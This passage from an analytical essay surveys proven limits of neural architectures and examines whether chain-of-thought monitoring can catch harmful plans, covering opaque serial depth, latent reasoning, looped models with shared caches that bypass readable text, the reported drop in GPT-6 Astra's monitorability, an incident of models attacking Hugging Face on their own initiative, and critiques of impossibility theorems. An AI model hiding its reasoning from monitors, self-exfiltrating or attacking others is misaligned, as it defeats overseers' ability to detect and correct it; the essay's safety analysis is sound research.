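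| Year | Limit | Assumption that gave way | Workaround published | Where the limit still applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Perceptrons with partial views cannot compute parity | Fixed detectors | 1986 | No current language model |
| 2019 | Hard attention cannot compute parity | One position per head | 2022 | No major language model |
| 2022 | One transformer pass stays inside TC0 | A single pass | 2021 | Every single pass |
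| 2023 | Attention takes quadratic time | SETH | 2026 (refutation) | Unknown |
| 2024 | S4 and Mamba cannot compose permutations, if TC0 differs from NC1 | Simple matrices | Same paper | Mamba layers |
| 2024 | Recurrent layers with positive multipliers cannot compute parity | Range of multipliers | Same paper | Recurrent layers of several large models |
| 2024 | A fixed memory cannot copy texts of any length | Recurrent layers only | 2017 (attention) | Purely recurrent models |
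| 2024 | Softmax attention thins out on long inputs | Unscaled scores | 2022 | Heads with plain softmax |
| 2024 | L layers cannot do L successive lookups | Depth and a single pass | Same paper | Decoders, on prompts of unrealistic length |
| 2025 | One vector per document cannot retrieve every set | A single vector | 2020 | Much of vector search |
| 2026 | No formula gives a sufficient training length | Unlimited input length | Same paper | No model with a finite context |

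These eleven cases make workarounds look more common than they are, because a successful workaround leads to a new paper that draws attention to the original, while failed attempts usually go unpublished. The cases are therefore better evidence of how people get around limits than of how likely they are to get around the next one.

None of the eleven proofs was wrong. The bound on attention lost its main support when SETH was refuted, but nobody has found the fast algorithm it ruled out. Chiang and Cholak's finer construction contradicted a broad reading of Hahn's paper but not its theorems.

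The most common workaround was to change the architecture, which was done in six of the eleven cases: perceptrons, both limits on recurrent matrices, fixed memory, attention dilution and single vectors. A model can get around the limits on the single pass and the chain of lookups by writing intermediate steps. The limit on training length disappears when the task is made easier by bounding the length of the inputs. The other two cases are the finer construction for parity and the refuted conjecture.

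In eight of the eleven cases, the workaround appeared in the same paper as the limit or was already known. For instance, theorists knew by 2021 how much intermediate tokens add to a transformer's power, a year before the proof that a single pass is limited to TC0. Workarounds come this early because researchers often prove a limit to show why a different design is worth building. In the other three cases, the workaround came 17, three and three years after the limit.

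Still, seven of the eleven limits apply to at least one system in use, although one of them matters only on prompts that nobody could write. Whether a limit applies to a particular system therefore depends more on whether its developer has adopted a workaround than on whether one has been found. Developers sometimes even give up expressivity they already had. According to Lahoti and colleagues, Mamba-2 is less expressive than the first Mamba because its developers wanted simpler and faster training.

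## The argument that long reasoning must be written down

Transformers get past the limits of a single forward pass mainly by writing out intermediate steps. This is the basis for the argument that a monitor could catch a harmful plan by reading the model's text.

The best-known version of this argument is in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which has 41 authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They describe an automated monitor that reads a model's chain of thought and flags anything suspicious, so that the developer can block the response, substitute a safer action or look more closely. They give two reasons to expect the text to be informative. The first is that models tend to think out loud even when they don't need to, though training could weaken that habit. The second is that models must think out loud on hard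 enough tasks, a stronger claim that relies on the architecture.

### The four premises

The argument from necessity has four premises:

1. A single forward pass has a bounded depth, so it can carry out only so many steps in sequence.
2. The most dangerous tasks need more sequential steps than that.
3. Text is the only route by which a result from a late layer can get back to an early one.
4. People can understand the text.

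If all four are true, a model that carries out a dangerous task has to leave readable intermediate results behind.

For an ordinary transformer, the claims about bounded depth and about the route back follow from the design. Layer 10 computes its output for a token from layer 9's outputs for that token and earlier ones. Information therefore moves up one layer at each step, and possibly forward in the text, but never down. A 60-layer model that has processed 100,000 tokens has applied its layers six million times, yet no result depends on a chain of more than 60 of those applications. After the top layer, the system picks one token and feeds it into the bottom layer of the next pass. Later passes can still look up what each layer computed for earlier tokens, but only at that same layer, so the token is the only thing that returns to the bottom layer.

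The chosen token is a very narrow channel. In Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, the vector at the top layer has 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits. The vocabulary has 262,144 entries, so the chosen token carries at most 18 bits.

Korbak and colleagues conclude only that some of the reasoning behind a hard task must appear in the text, and they acknowledge that the incriminating part might be missing. They treat the claims about dangerous tasks and readable text as empirical, and expect both to weaken as models improve.

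### Counting the steps in one pass

The theorem that puts a single pass inside TC0 doesn't give a number of steps to compare with the number a task needs. Counting layers gives a number, but it is unclear what to count. An attention layer does more sequential work than a simple multiplication, and a normalization step may or may not count as a layer.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) borrows the measure from circuit theory. Its circuits work on numbers instead of bits. A gate either combines two numbers, by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the maximum, or applies a function to a single number. Adding n numbers then takes log₂ n levels, rounded up, because the circuit adds them in pairs. The depth of a network is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function and whose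 size is at most polynomial in the number of weights. Without the size limit, a huge lookup table would make almost any network count as shallow.

Whoever applies the measure then marks some points in the computation as interpretable. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation that does not pass through a marked point. If we mark the tokens of an ordinary language model, its opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass, no matter how many tokens it writes.

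Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the count with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron ends with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies the ReLU, which takes 2 steps.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies four values by weights (1 step), adds the results in pairs (2 steps) and applies the ReLU (1 step), which makes 4.
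- The output multiplies four values (1 step) and adds them (2 steps), which makes 3.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The network performs 47 operations in all, but most of them can happen at the same time.

They applied the same method to Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum context lengths.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
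| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

In the smallest model, 22 layers attend only to the last 512 tokens and have a depth of 169 each. The other four attend to the whole context and have a depth of 181 each. Reading in the token, applying the last normalization and producing the output add 48 in total. Doubling the context would add only 8 steps, because each of the four full-attention layers sums over all the tokens twice and each sum gets one level deeper.

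These figures are upper bounds, since nobody knows how to find the shallowest equivalent circuit. An upper bound is the right kind of figure for a safety argument, because it limits what the model can do without writing. But the bound depends heavily on the rules for counting depth. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has published a variant of the measure with more permissive gates, and under its rules the bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954. The network is the same, so a depth means little unless it is reported with the counting rules or with another model's depth under the same rules.

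Comparisons between models also need to account for the number of layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that automatically computes looser bounds on depth. It gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only part of the weights, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which has a similar number of active weights. They infer that mixture-of-experts designs probably have lower depth, but the layer count explains most of the difference. Their example has only 28 layers and Gemma has 48, and a 28-layer version of Gemma would have a bound of about 6,600.

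### What fits inside the bound

A depth of 4,490 allows plans of more than 4,490 steps, because a circuit can do an enormous amount of work at each level.

Suppose a puzzle has 1,024 positions and a table shows which positions are one move apart. A circuit can find every pair of positions at most two moves apart by checking every possible stop in between, which takes one level of AND gates and ten levels of OR gates. Repeating the procedure on each new table covers four moves, then eight. After ten rounds and 110 levels, the table covers plans of up to 1,024 moves. The circuit has about 21 billion gates, but its depth is only a fortieth of the bound for the smallest Gemma model.

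Gemma may still be unable to do this. In Altabaa and colleagues' tests, language models without written reasoning failed at path-finding on much smaller problems. But the depth bound cannot explain that failure, and it does not rule out success by a better-trained model.

The premise about dangerous tasks is still plausible because the trick can require too many gates. The number of gates grows with the cube of the number of positions, and a realistic situation has far too many possible states to list. Some planning problems also don't seem to benefit from parallel work at all. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis about planning when actions have uncertain outcomes. If a widely believed conjecture is true, no family of circuits of reasonable size and depth proportional to log n can solve that problem. They take this as a sign that a network of limited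 depth would have difficulty planning much in one pass. The theorem doesn't prove this, since it is conditional, concerns the worst case as problems grow, and gives no size at which a depth of 5,000 would stop being enough.

Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute has raised this objection with specialists in circuit complexity. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026) quotes him as saying that their shared view so far is that a bound on depth is useful only if it is very low. Irving calls a depth in the hundreds "a fake bound". The post takes this to mean hundreds of layers, because existing models already perform many times more than a hundred sequential operations.

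Even when a task needs more depth than one pass offers, the argument guarantees very little text. Suppose a task takes at least 50,000 sequential steps and one pass offers 5,000. The model then needs at least ten passes, so it must write at least nine intermediate tokens. With Gemma's vocabulary, nine tokens carry at most 162 bits. Real models write thousands of tokens on hard problems, partly because they don't use their layers nearly as efficiently as the bound allows and partly because they learned to reason from human writing. A monitor benefits from all that text, but the depth bound guarantees only nine tokens, and most of the text comes from the models' propensity to write out their reasoning and the limits of their training.

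It is also unclear how much reasoning serious harm requires. Korbak and colleagues think that acts which need planning and the avoidance of detection, such as sabotage or a model copying its own weights out of a company, probably require a lot. But they call the question open and point out that some harmful acts will need hardly any reasoning once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work. In July 2026 several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative, and the post on Astra's architecture says this lowered its author's estimate of how much unwritten reasoning it takes to subvert oversight. Nobody has calculated the minimum depth of any such task, so there is no figure to compare with 4,490 or 11,662.

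### How latent reasoning and loops change the number

Depth is more useful for comparing designs than for certifying one. Redwood's variant, which Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) describe in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, serves this purpose. A gate may compute any function of two 32-bit values, and a circuit may have at most 10²⁶ gates. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a context of S tokens, the depth is roughly

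L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with each logarithm rounded up.

Most of this comes from adding up long lists of numbers. In each layer, the longest path includes three sums over d numbers, one over the feed-forward network's 4d, one over the 128 numbers in an attention head, and one over the S tokens. Everything else takes another 8 steps. Since log₂ 4d is log₂ d + 2 and log₂ 128 is 7, the constant is 2 + 7 + 8 = 17.

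A model with 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 5,160 per pass. The base-2 logarithms of the vector length and context length are 13 and 17, so each layer has a depth of 52 + 17 + 17 = 86. Doubling the vector length would add 240 steps to the pass, and extending the context eightfold would add 180. Adding layers increases depth more, but developers have added them slowly. Sheffield and colleagues estimate from open models that depth grows with roughly the eighth root of training compute. If compute keeps increasing fivefold a year, depth will grow by about 22% a year and double every three to four years. Among open models that reason in text, they found none with a depth above 17,000.

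Latent reasoning lets a model do far more serial computation without writing anything down. The model feeds the vector from its top layer straight back into the bottom layer, without choosing a token. Researchers at Meta tried this in a system called COCONUT. Each step extends the same unwritten computation, so 1,000 latent steps multiply the depth by 1,000, to about 5.2 million. Ordinary scaling, at 22% a year, would take about 34 years to reach that depth.

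Recurrent depth lies between the two. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, so its depth is the number of those layers multiplied by the number of loops. The table applies this calculation to the 60-layer model.

| How the model takes 1,000 intermediate steps | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Writes a token after each pass | 5,160 |
| Writes a token after running its layers twice | 10,320 |
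| Writes a token after running its layers four times | 20,640 |
| Feeds vectors back and writes nothing | about 5.2 million |

A 30-layer model that runs its layers twice is as deep as a 60-layer model that runs them once, so a looped model doesn't have to be deeper than an ordinary one. Looping is a concern because the number of loops is much easier to raise than the number of layers.

Popular designs for layers that carry a memory from token to token may be less opaque than latent reasoning, because much shallower circuits can compute them than Brown-Cohen and colleagues' general bound for recurrent networks suggests. That bound grows in proportion to the length of the text. Mamba's updates are so simple that a circuit can combine them in pairs, and so compute the effect of a million tokens in about 20 rounds. This same simplicity prevents Mamba from tracking permutations of five objects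 if TC0 and NC1 differ. A circuit can also combine DeltaNet's updates in pairs, though each round takes more steps. Sheffield and colleagues therefore count both designs as moderate increases in depth. They consider Kimi-K3, a large open model with DeltaNet-style layers, somewhat concerning for this reason, though probably less so than if it had reached the same depth by stacking ordinary layers.

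The measure can also overstate how much a model can reason unseen. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another open model, repeats a normalization procedure many times in each of its 61 layers, which adds 12,200 steps to its longest path. Each run of the procedure takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it cannot contribute to a plan. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. Because the measure counts trivial calculations the same as steps of reasoning, a high depth is a reason to examine the design but doesn't by itself show that the model can reason unseen.

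### How shared cached state could open a second route

Looped transformers can also violate the premise that information can return to the early layers only through text, depending on a detail of how they use memory.

A language model stores the vectors that its attention layers computed for earlier tokens in a key-value cache, so it doesn't have to compute them again. In an ordinary transformer, layer 10 reads only the entries that layer 10 wrote, so the cache never carries information from a higher layer to a lower one. A looped model can follow the same rule by keeping separate entries for each loop. The third loop then reads only what the third loop wrote for earlier tokens, so the opaque path is never longer than the loops for one token.

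Separate cache entries for each loop take up a lot of memory, so a designer may prefer to have loops share them. Suppose a model runs eight loops per token but has cache space for only four. The fifth loop overwrites the first loop's entries, the sixth overwrites the second's, and so on. When the next token arrives, its first loop reads what the fifth loop wrote for the previous token. A result that has been through four loops therefore enters the first loop without passing through text. By the time the new token reaches its fifth loop, the result has been through eight. It then enters the first loop of the following token and goes through another four.

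The model still writes a token after every eight loops, but over 1,000 tokens, the longest opaque path grows to about 4,000 loops. If each loop has 15 layers like those in the earlier example, the depth rises from 10,320 to about 5.2 million, the same as latent reasoning would give. The model would still write text, but long reasoning would no longer have to go through it.

Sheffield and colleagues note that the 2025 paper by Geiping and colleagues that introduced Huginn, one of the best-known looped language models, already proposed sharing the cache between loops. They count this as a very large increase in depth because depth then grows in proportion to the number of tokens. A developer's statement that its model runs only a few loops per token is therefore not enough to establish the relevant depth, which is that of the longest opaque path through the whole response. Calculating it requires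 knowing which cache entries each loop can read.

Other kinds of memory raise the same problem. Saving notes in ordinary text doesn't increase the depth of a model's opaque computation, even if the model reads them weeks later. But if it saves vectors, processes them in a later session and saves the results, the opaque computation can continue from session to session. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find no bound on its depth in terms of the network's size and the length of the text.

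### Whether people can understand the text

The reason to expect readable text is how models are trained, not circuit theory. A model first learns to predict human writing, so it starts out using words roughly as people do. Korbak and colleagues call this a natural language prior. They warn that it may fade as developers scale up reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers without checking how the model reached them. In earlier experiments, models trained with such rewards drifted away from legible English.

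Both versions of opaque serial depth depend on which text counts as readable, and this choice affects the result more than any detail of the gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether people or other models can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone. The other is to check whether training mainly rewarded the text for resembling human writing or for being useful to the model. Where the answer is unclear, they suggest replacing the text with a paraphrase. If the model then does worse, it may have been using something other than the text's meaning, although unfamiliar wording alone can also hurt performance.

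Sheffield and colleagues wanted a standard that a developer can apply before training begins. They count an output as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, its vocabulary has gained no new symbols that lack a human meaning, and nobody has altered the model to treat the symbols as another kind of data. This test rules out reasoning in invented tokens, but a model still passes if its English decays into gibberish during reinforcement learning. They knowingly accept this because nobody can predict the decay in advance. A model could therefore keep a depth of 5,160 by this measure while its text became useless to a monitor.

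Readable text may also reveal results without the reasoning behind them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a text diffusion model, which produces a whole draft at once and revises it repeatedly. If one draft gives the answer as 8 and the next gives it as 7, we know the model changed its answer, but not why. Such a model can have as low an opaque serial depth as an ordinary one, because every draft is readable.

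### The case of GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026 the news site The Information reported, in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, that OpenAI had used a new technique called recurrent depth in its forthcoming model Astra. Its source was someone with knowledge of the model's development. According to the report, the technique wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself, but people inside OpenAI and elsewhere worried about what would happen if developers took it further.

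Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who co-wrote the 2025 paper, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several experts feared Astra itself less than the precedent, which other companies might follow with many more loops.

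Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper, replied within hours. He wrote that the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. If Pachocki meant the longest path between readable tokens, Astra is far from latent reasoning, which would have multiplied that depth by hundreds or thousands. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project had called the news very bad, but after reading the reply he took the change to be a minor increase.

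The reply leaves out several facts the argument needs. GPT-4's depth is not public, so the statement gives no absolute number. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the models just before Astra may have been shallower. Sheffield and colleagues consider it possible that Astra is two or three times as deep as its predecessors. Pachocki also didn't say whether his figure covers one token or a whole response, which would matter if the loops shared cached state, though there is no public evidence that they do. Greenblatt pointed out that a low depth could be a setting that OpenAI can easily raise.

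How far anyone could raise it is uncertain. The post on Astra's architecture puts the model's loop count at three or four, which is a guess. The post's survey of the research, which an AI model compiled, suggests that loop counts have fallen as looped models have grown. Huginn, with 3.5 billion weights, was trained with 32 loops on average and could run with 64. Later models used four and then two. If this trend holds at the scale of commercial models, many loops may not be worth the compute they need.

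OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and reported that it was harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls the decrease in monitorability substantial, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. But OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide its reasoning on tasks that require written reasoning, which is what the argument from necessity predicts. However, fewer tasks now require writing. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the tasks Astra can do without writing at roughly 15 to 40 minutes of human work, compared with about three minutes for GPT-5.5.

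OpenAI's staff do not attribute the decline to the architecture. Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2025 paper and now at OpenAI, says the cause is a jump in intelligence. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that the company's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing" and gives three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise. They have become better at controlling their own reasoning. Better pretraining has also made them much smarter without written reasoning.

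Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra is hard to monitor*, doubts that capability alone explains the decline, which is larger than earlier trends would suggest. Recurrent depth is one possible cause, but so are changes in the training data and unintended pressure on the chain of thought. Sheffield and colleagues also call the cause unclear, but say the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

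Doubling a model's depth could more than double its time horizon without written reasoning. The post on Astra's architecture cites a rough finding from the time-horizon study by Gould, Ward and colleagues that having 1.3 times as many layers is associated with a doubling of this horizon. At that rate, twice the depth would lengthen the horizon about sixfold, which is within the range of the observed jump. This is weak evidence for the architectural explanation, since the finding comes from a comparison of open models with several confounders, and running the same layers again probably helps less than adding new ones. If Astra turned out to be no deeper than GPT-5.5, the jump would count more heavily against the argument, because the range of unwritten reasoning would have grown severalfold with no change in the depth bound.

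A direct test would be to train two models with equal compute that differ only in whether they loop, then compare how much each has to write on the same tasks. Only OpenAI could run this test for a model of Astra's size and design.

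## Theorems said to show that AI cannot be capable, or cannot be made safe

The case for monitoring written reasoning uses a limit on one forward pass to support one kind of safeguard. Other authors draw far broader conclusions from impossibility theorems: that AI agents must fail at hard tasks, that human-like AI is out of reach, that errors are inevitable, or that nobody can verify a powerful system's safety. In each case, the theorem alone doesn't justify the conclusion.

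### From one pass to an agent

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue that language models can neither carry out nor check tasks beyond a certain complexity. They start from three premises:

1. Given N tokens, with d numbers for each, a language model performs roughly N²·d operations, whatever the tokens are.
2. Some tasks require more operations than that, such as those that take n³ steps for an input of size n.
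3. No method completes a task in fewer steps than the task requires.

They conclude that a language model, or an agent built on one, will "unavoidably hallucinate" on such tasks. They also count a right answer as a hallucination if the model did not properly carry out the task, so correct answers cannot refute the claim.

A model runs a pass for every token it writes, so an agent's total computation grows with the length of its response. The argument treats that total as the computation of a single pass. Sikka and Sikka counted about 109 billion operations in a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, for any prompt of 17 tokens, or 6.4 billion per token. At that rate, a response of 10,000 tokens takes at least 64 trillion operations.

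The measurement doesn't fit their formula either. With N = 17, N²·d equals 109 billion only if d is about 378 million, but this model uses 3,072 numbers per token. The measurement instead matches the number of operations needed to use the model's roughly 3.2 billion weights, each of which takes one multiplication and one addition per token. That number grows in proportion to N, and attention's quadratic computation exceeds it only on long inputs.

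Two of the paper's examples are within the budget. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps by the schoolbook method, but a prompt containing both matrices has at least 2n² tokens. The budget, N²·d, is then at least 4n⁴·d, which exceeds n³ for every n. The other example is counting the strings of length k that can be formed from n tokens. Listing them would take about n^k steps, but the answer is n^k, which a model can calculate without listing them.

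Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, because each step is still a pass of limited complexity and the budget for reasoning tokens is too small for many tasks. The first reason fails if the model can split a task into steps that each fit into one pass, which is how intermediate text lets a transformer simulate any computer program. The token budget is a real constraint, but a model can often get around it by writing code. For example, they mention the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. With 20 discs, the solution takes 1,048,575 moves, which few models could write out, but a program of a few lines can print them all.

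Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* replies that deployed agents write and run code and call solvers, so the proof doesn't describe them. Sikka and Sikka concede much of this. They list composite systems among the ways to mitigate the limits, and write that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". An agent with a code interpreter is a composite system, so given this caveat, the theorem doesn't establish its conclusion about agents.

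Sikka and Sikka calculate that checking whether a route through 20 cities is the shortest requires comparing about 10¹⁷ routes without shortcuts. A method from 1962, which stores the best route through each subset of cities, takes roughly n²·2ⁿ steps for n cities. For 20 cities that is about 420 million steps, far fewer than the small Llama model performed on its 17 tokens. With enough cities, this method also becomes too slow for any agent, whether a language model, a human expert or ordinary software.

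### Learning human behaviour from data

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that no learning method can produce human-like AI from data in a realistic amount of time. They imagine an engineer who can draw perfect examples of how people behaved in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. The engineer only has to find, with reasonable probability, a program that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance.

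Van Rooij and colleagues' first premise is that a fast method for the engineer's task would also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, a source produces strings labelled 0 or 1, and either some small program predicts every label or no small program does noticeably better than guessing. We could find out which by running the engineer's learning method on the data and testing the resulting program on new examples. If it beats chance, a perfect program must exist. The second premise is Hirahara's 2022 proof that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable. They conclude that the engineer's task is intractable too, and that any AI built in the next few decades will almost certainly be a "decoy" with errors that nobody can keep small.

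Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, finds the gap in the first premise. The data in the thought experiment describe human behaviour, but the proof allows data from any source, because the learning method has to work on whatever Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. Human behaviour is highly structured (a chess player's moves, for example, follow the rules of chess), so a method could learn it well and still fail on these artificial data. The proof therefore shows that some functions are hard to learn, which theorists have known since the 1980s.

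Guerzhoy supports this by replacing "human-like AI" in the proof with "image recognition". The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that no network can feasibly learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. A network had learned to do this by 2012. Van Rooij and colleagues cannot easily dismiss this example, because they extend their own conclusion to single abilities such as perception.

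Another difficulty is that the theorem is supposed to rule out even beating chance. Given a page of text, language models predict the next word a person wrote far more often than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that the task may be solvable for very simple situations, and they expect rigorous tests to expose large differences from people in the rest. But a system could show such differences and still beat chance.

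To repair the proof, someone would have to define the distribution of human behaviour precisely and show that it is hard to learn even for methods whose built-in tendencies suit it. Guerzhoy argues that people usually need pen and paper to carry out an arbitrary algorithm, and that the written steps could make the function easier to learn. This is a reply to the possible argument that human behaviour must include hard-to-learn functions because people can carry out any algorithm. Guerzhoy acknowledges that none of this proves that learning from data will produce human-like AI.

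Many other arguments about the limits of language models have not been developed into proofs. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts them by what they claim about human-level language: that no computer can produce it, that computing it takes too long, that models cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data, that models cannot represent it, or that it isn't a computation at all. Many turn out to be claims about learning, such as the claim that language models lack a model of the world. A large enough network could represent one, so the question is whether training on text produces it.

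Guerzhoy finds that even the arguments one can state precisely are "far from admitting proof", usually because cognitive science hasn't defined the relevant abilities well enough or because worst-case results don't describe typical cases. The classification involves judgement, since most of the original arguments were informal. Guerzhoy also points out that a physical process on Earth has already produced beings with human-level language. Anyone who thinks producing such beings is intractable for physical processes must therefore either doubt that P differs from NP or believe in an astronomically lucky event. A third possibility is that the problem is hard in general but this instance was not. That also weakens the original argument, because the instance AI developers face may be manageable too.

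### Errors on infinitely many questions

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, define truth as a function that assigns one correct answer to every question, and say that a model hallucinates if any of its answers differs from the function's. Their first premise is the theorem that, for any list of models that a program can generate, there is a truth function for which every model on the list hallucinates. The second premise is that real language models belong to such a list, and the third is that this formal world is part of the real one. They conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world.

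The proof is a diagonal argument, a technique from Georg Cantor. We number the models and the questions, then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. To make every model wrong infinitely often, we define the correct answer to question i as one that none of the first i models gave. Model 5, for example, is then wrong about question 5 and every later question.

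The theorem is correct, but its truth function is constructed only to differ from the models' answers. The third premise has to connect this function to real questions, and it doesn't, because the correct answer to a real question, such as what the capital of France is, doesn't depend on a model's output. A better reason to expect some errors is that no program can solve certain real problems, such as deciding, for any two statements of first-order logic, whether one follows from the other. A model that always answers yes or no to such questions will sometimes be wrong, though it could avoid these errors by declining to answer.

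A model that is wrong about infinitely many questions can still make errors extremely rarely. Suppose half of all questions are one character long, a quarter are two characters long, an eighth are three, and so on, and a model is wrong about every question longer than 30 characters. There are infinitely many such questions, but the chance that any given question is one of them is less than one in a billion. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove a general result of this kind in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. With enough good training data and some knowledge of how long inputs tend to be, a suitable learning method can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as we like, even when the diagonal argument guarantees that the model will hallucinate on infinitely many inputs.

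This shows that inevitable errors need not be frequent, but it offers little practical reassurance. Suzuki and colleagues assume nothing about the structure of the truth, so a learner cannot infer the answer to one question from the answers to others. It must already have seen nearly every question people are likely to ask, and no data set contains them all. Neither theorem gives a particular model's error rate, so a developer who needs it has to measure it.

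Xu and colleagues also tested five models on listing every string of a given length made from the letters a and b. The best two succeeded up to length six, and all five failed at length seven. They present this as support for their claim that models limited to polynomial time must fail at tasks whose answers grow exponentially. But the answer at length seven has only 128 strings, or 896 characters, which fits easily in every model's context window, so exponential growth cannot explain the failure. The prompt also told the models not to respond with a script, although a system that can run code could easily complete the task with one.

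Xu and colleagues infer from their theorem that language models cannot make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids such as guardrails, knowledge bases and human control. This may be good advice, but the existence of an error somewhere doesn't support it. Their definition of hallucination is broad enough to include a pocket calculator's failures. Whether to let a model make such decisions depends on how often it errs in that use, how much harm an error does, and how the alternatives compare. Xu and colleagues also state that their theorem doesn't apply to models that receive information about the truth from databases or tools.

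### Verified safety and the hardest case

*The Alignment Trap* presents five "pillars of impossibility". The one about computation has the following structure:

1. More powerful systems can do more harm, so society will tolerate fewer failures, perhaps one in a billion decisions.
2. Verifying that a system meets such a tolerance is coNP-complete.
3. For powerful systems, solving a coNP-complete problem could take longer than the age of the universe.

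The conclusion is that nobody can verify that a powerful system is safe enough.

In a coNP problem, a single counterexample proves that the answer is no. For coNP-complete problems, the hardest of these, theorists expect that no method is fast in every case. The proof turns a logical formula with m variables into a policy, a rule for choosing actions, whose m input bits set the values of the variables. The policy acts safely when those values make the formula true and unsafely when they make it false. It is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for every setting of its variables, and deciding whether a formula has this property is a standard coNP-complete problem.

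A formula may be false for just one setting, which gives a policy with m input bits a failure rate of 1 in 2^m. The proof therefore covers only tolerances smaller than that. One in a billion is about 1 in 2³⁰, so the proof covers this tolerance only for policies with fewer than 30 input bits. Such a policy has at most 537 million possible inputs, and a computer can test them all. For a policy with 1,000 input bits, the proof covers only tolerances below about 1 in 10³⁰¹. The paper mistakenly claims the reverse, that a tolerance of one in a billion falls inside the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system.

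Another theorem in *The Alignment Trap* is supposed to extend results about perfect safety to every small tolerance, but its proof in effect assumes that every system that fails at most once in a thousand decisions also fails at most once in a million, when the reverse is true. The theorem's conclusion that systems within the tolerance have zero volume among all settings of the weights also contradicts its assumption that the failure rate changes continuously with the weights. If a perfectly safe setting exists, continuity implies that all settings close enough to it are within the tolerance, and together they normally have positive volume. In the paper's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 random linear policies (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the chosen threshold of 1%, which also suggests that the volume is positive.

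Testing can provide evidence where proof is too hard. About three billion representative tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion. At 1,000 decisions per second, those tests would take 35 days. But the tests have to resemble real use, and someone has to recognize a failure when it occurs.

The paper is most persuasive when it argues that good average behaviour is not enough, because a capable system may seek out edge cases, may behave well only while people are testing it, and may do irreversible harm with one failure. These are sound reasons to want safety on every input. But the coNP result concerns a different worst case, the hardest policy a verifier could be given. Just as engineers can choose programs that obviously halt, a developer can sometimes choose a policy that is easy to verify, such as a controller that can issue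 only ten harmless commands. With a large neural network, training determines the policy, which may be very hard to verify, though the theorem doesn't show how likely this is.

The argument about edge cases also counts against the conclusion. Finding an input on which a policy fails refutes the claim that the policy is safe. If worst-case hardness stopped developers from finding such inputs, it would also stop a capable system that had to search for them. If the system could find them, developers could use a similar system to look for them first, although an unsuccessful search would not prove that none exist.

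The exception is a system that already knows a hidden trigger and doesn't have to search for it. *The Alignment Trap* tries to cover this case with a policy whose failures depend on a secret key. But this policy fails on about half of all inputs, so 20 random tests would miss the problem only about one time in a million. A policy that failed on only a single secret input would be much harder to catch by testing.

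### The same errors with opposite conclusions

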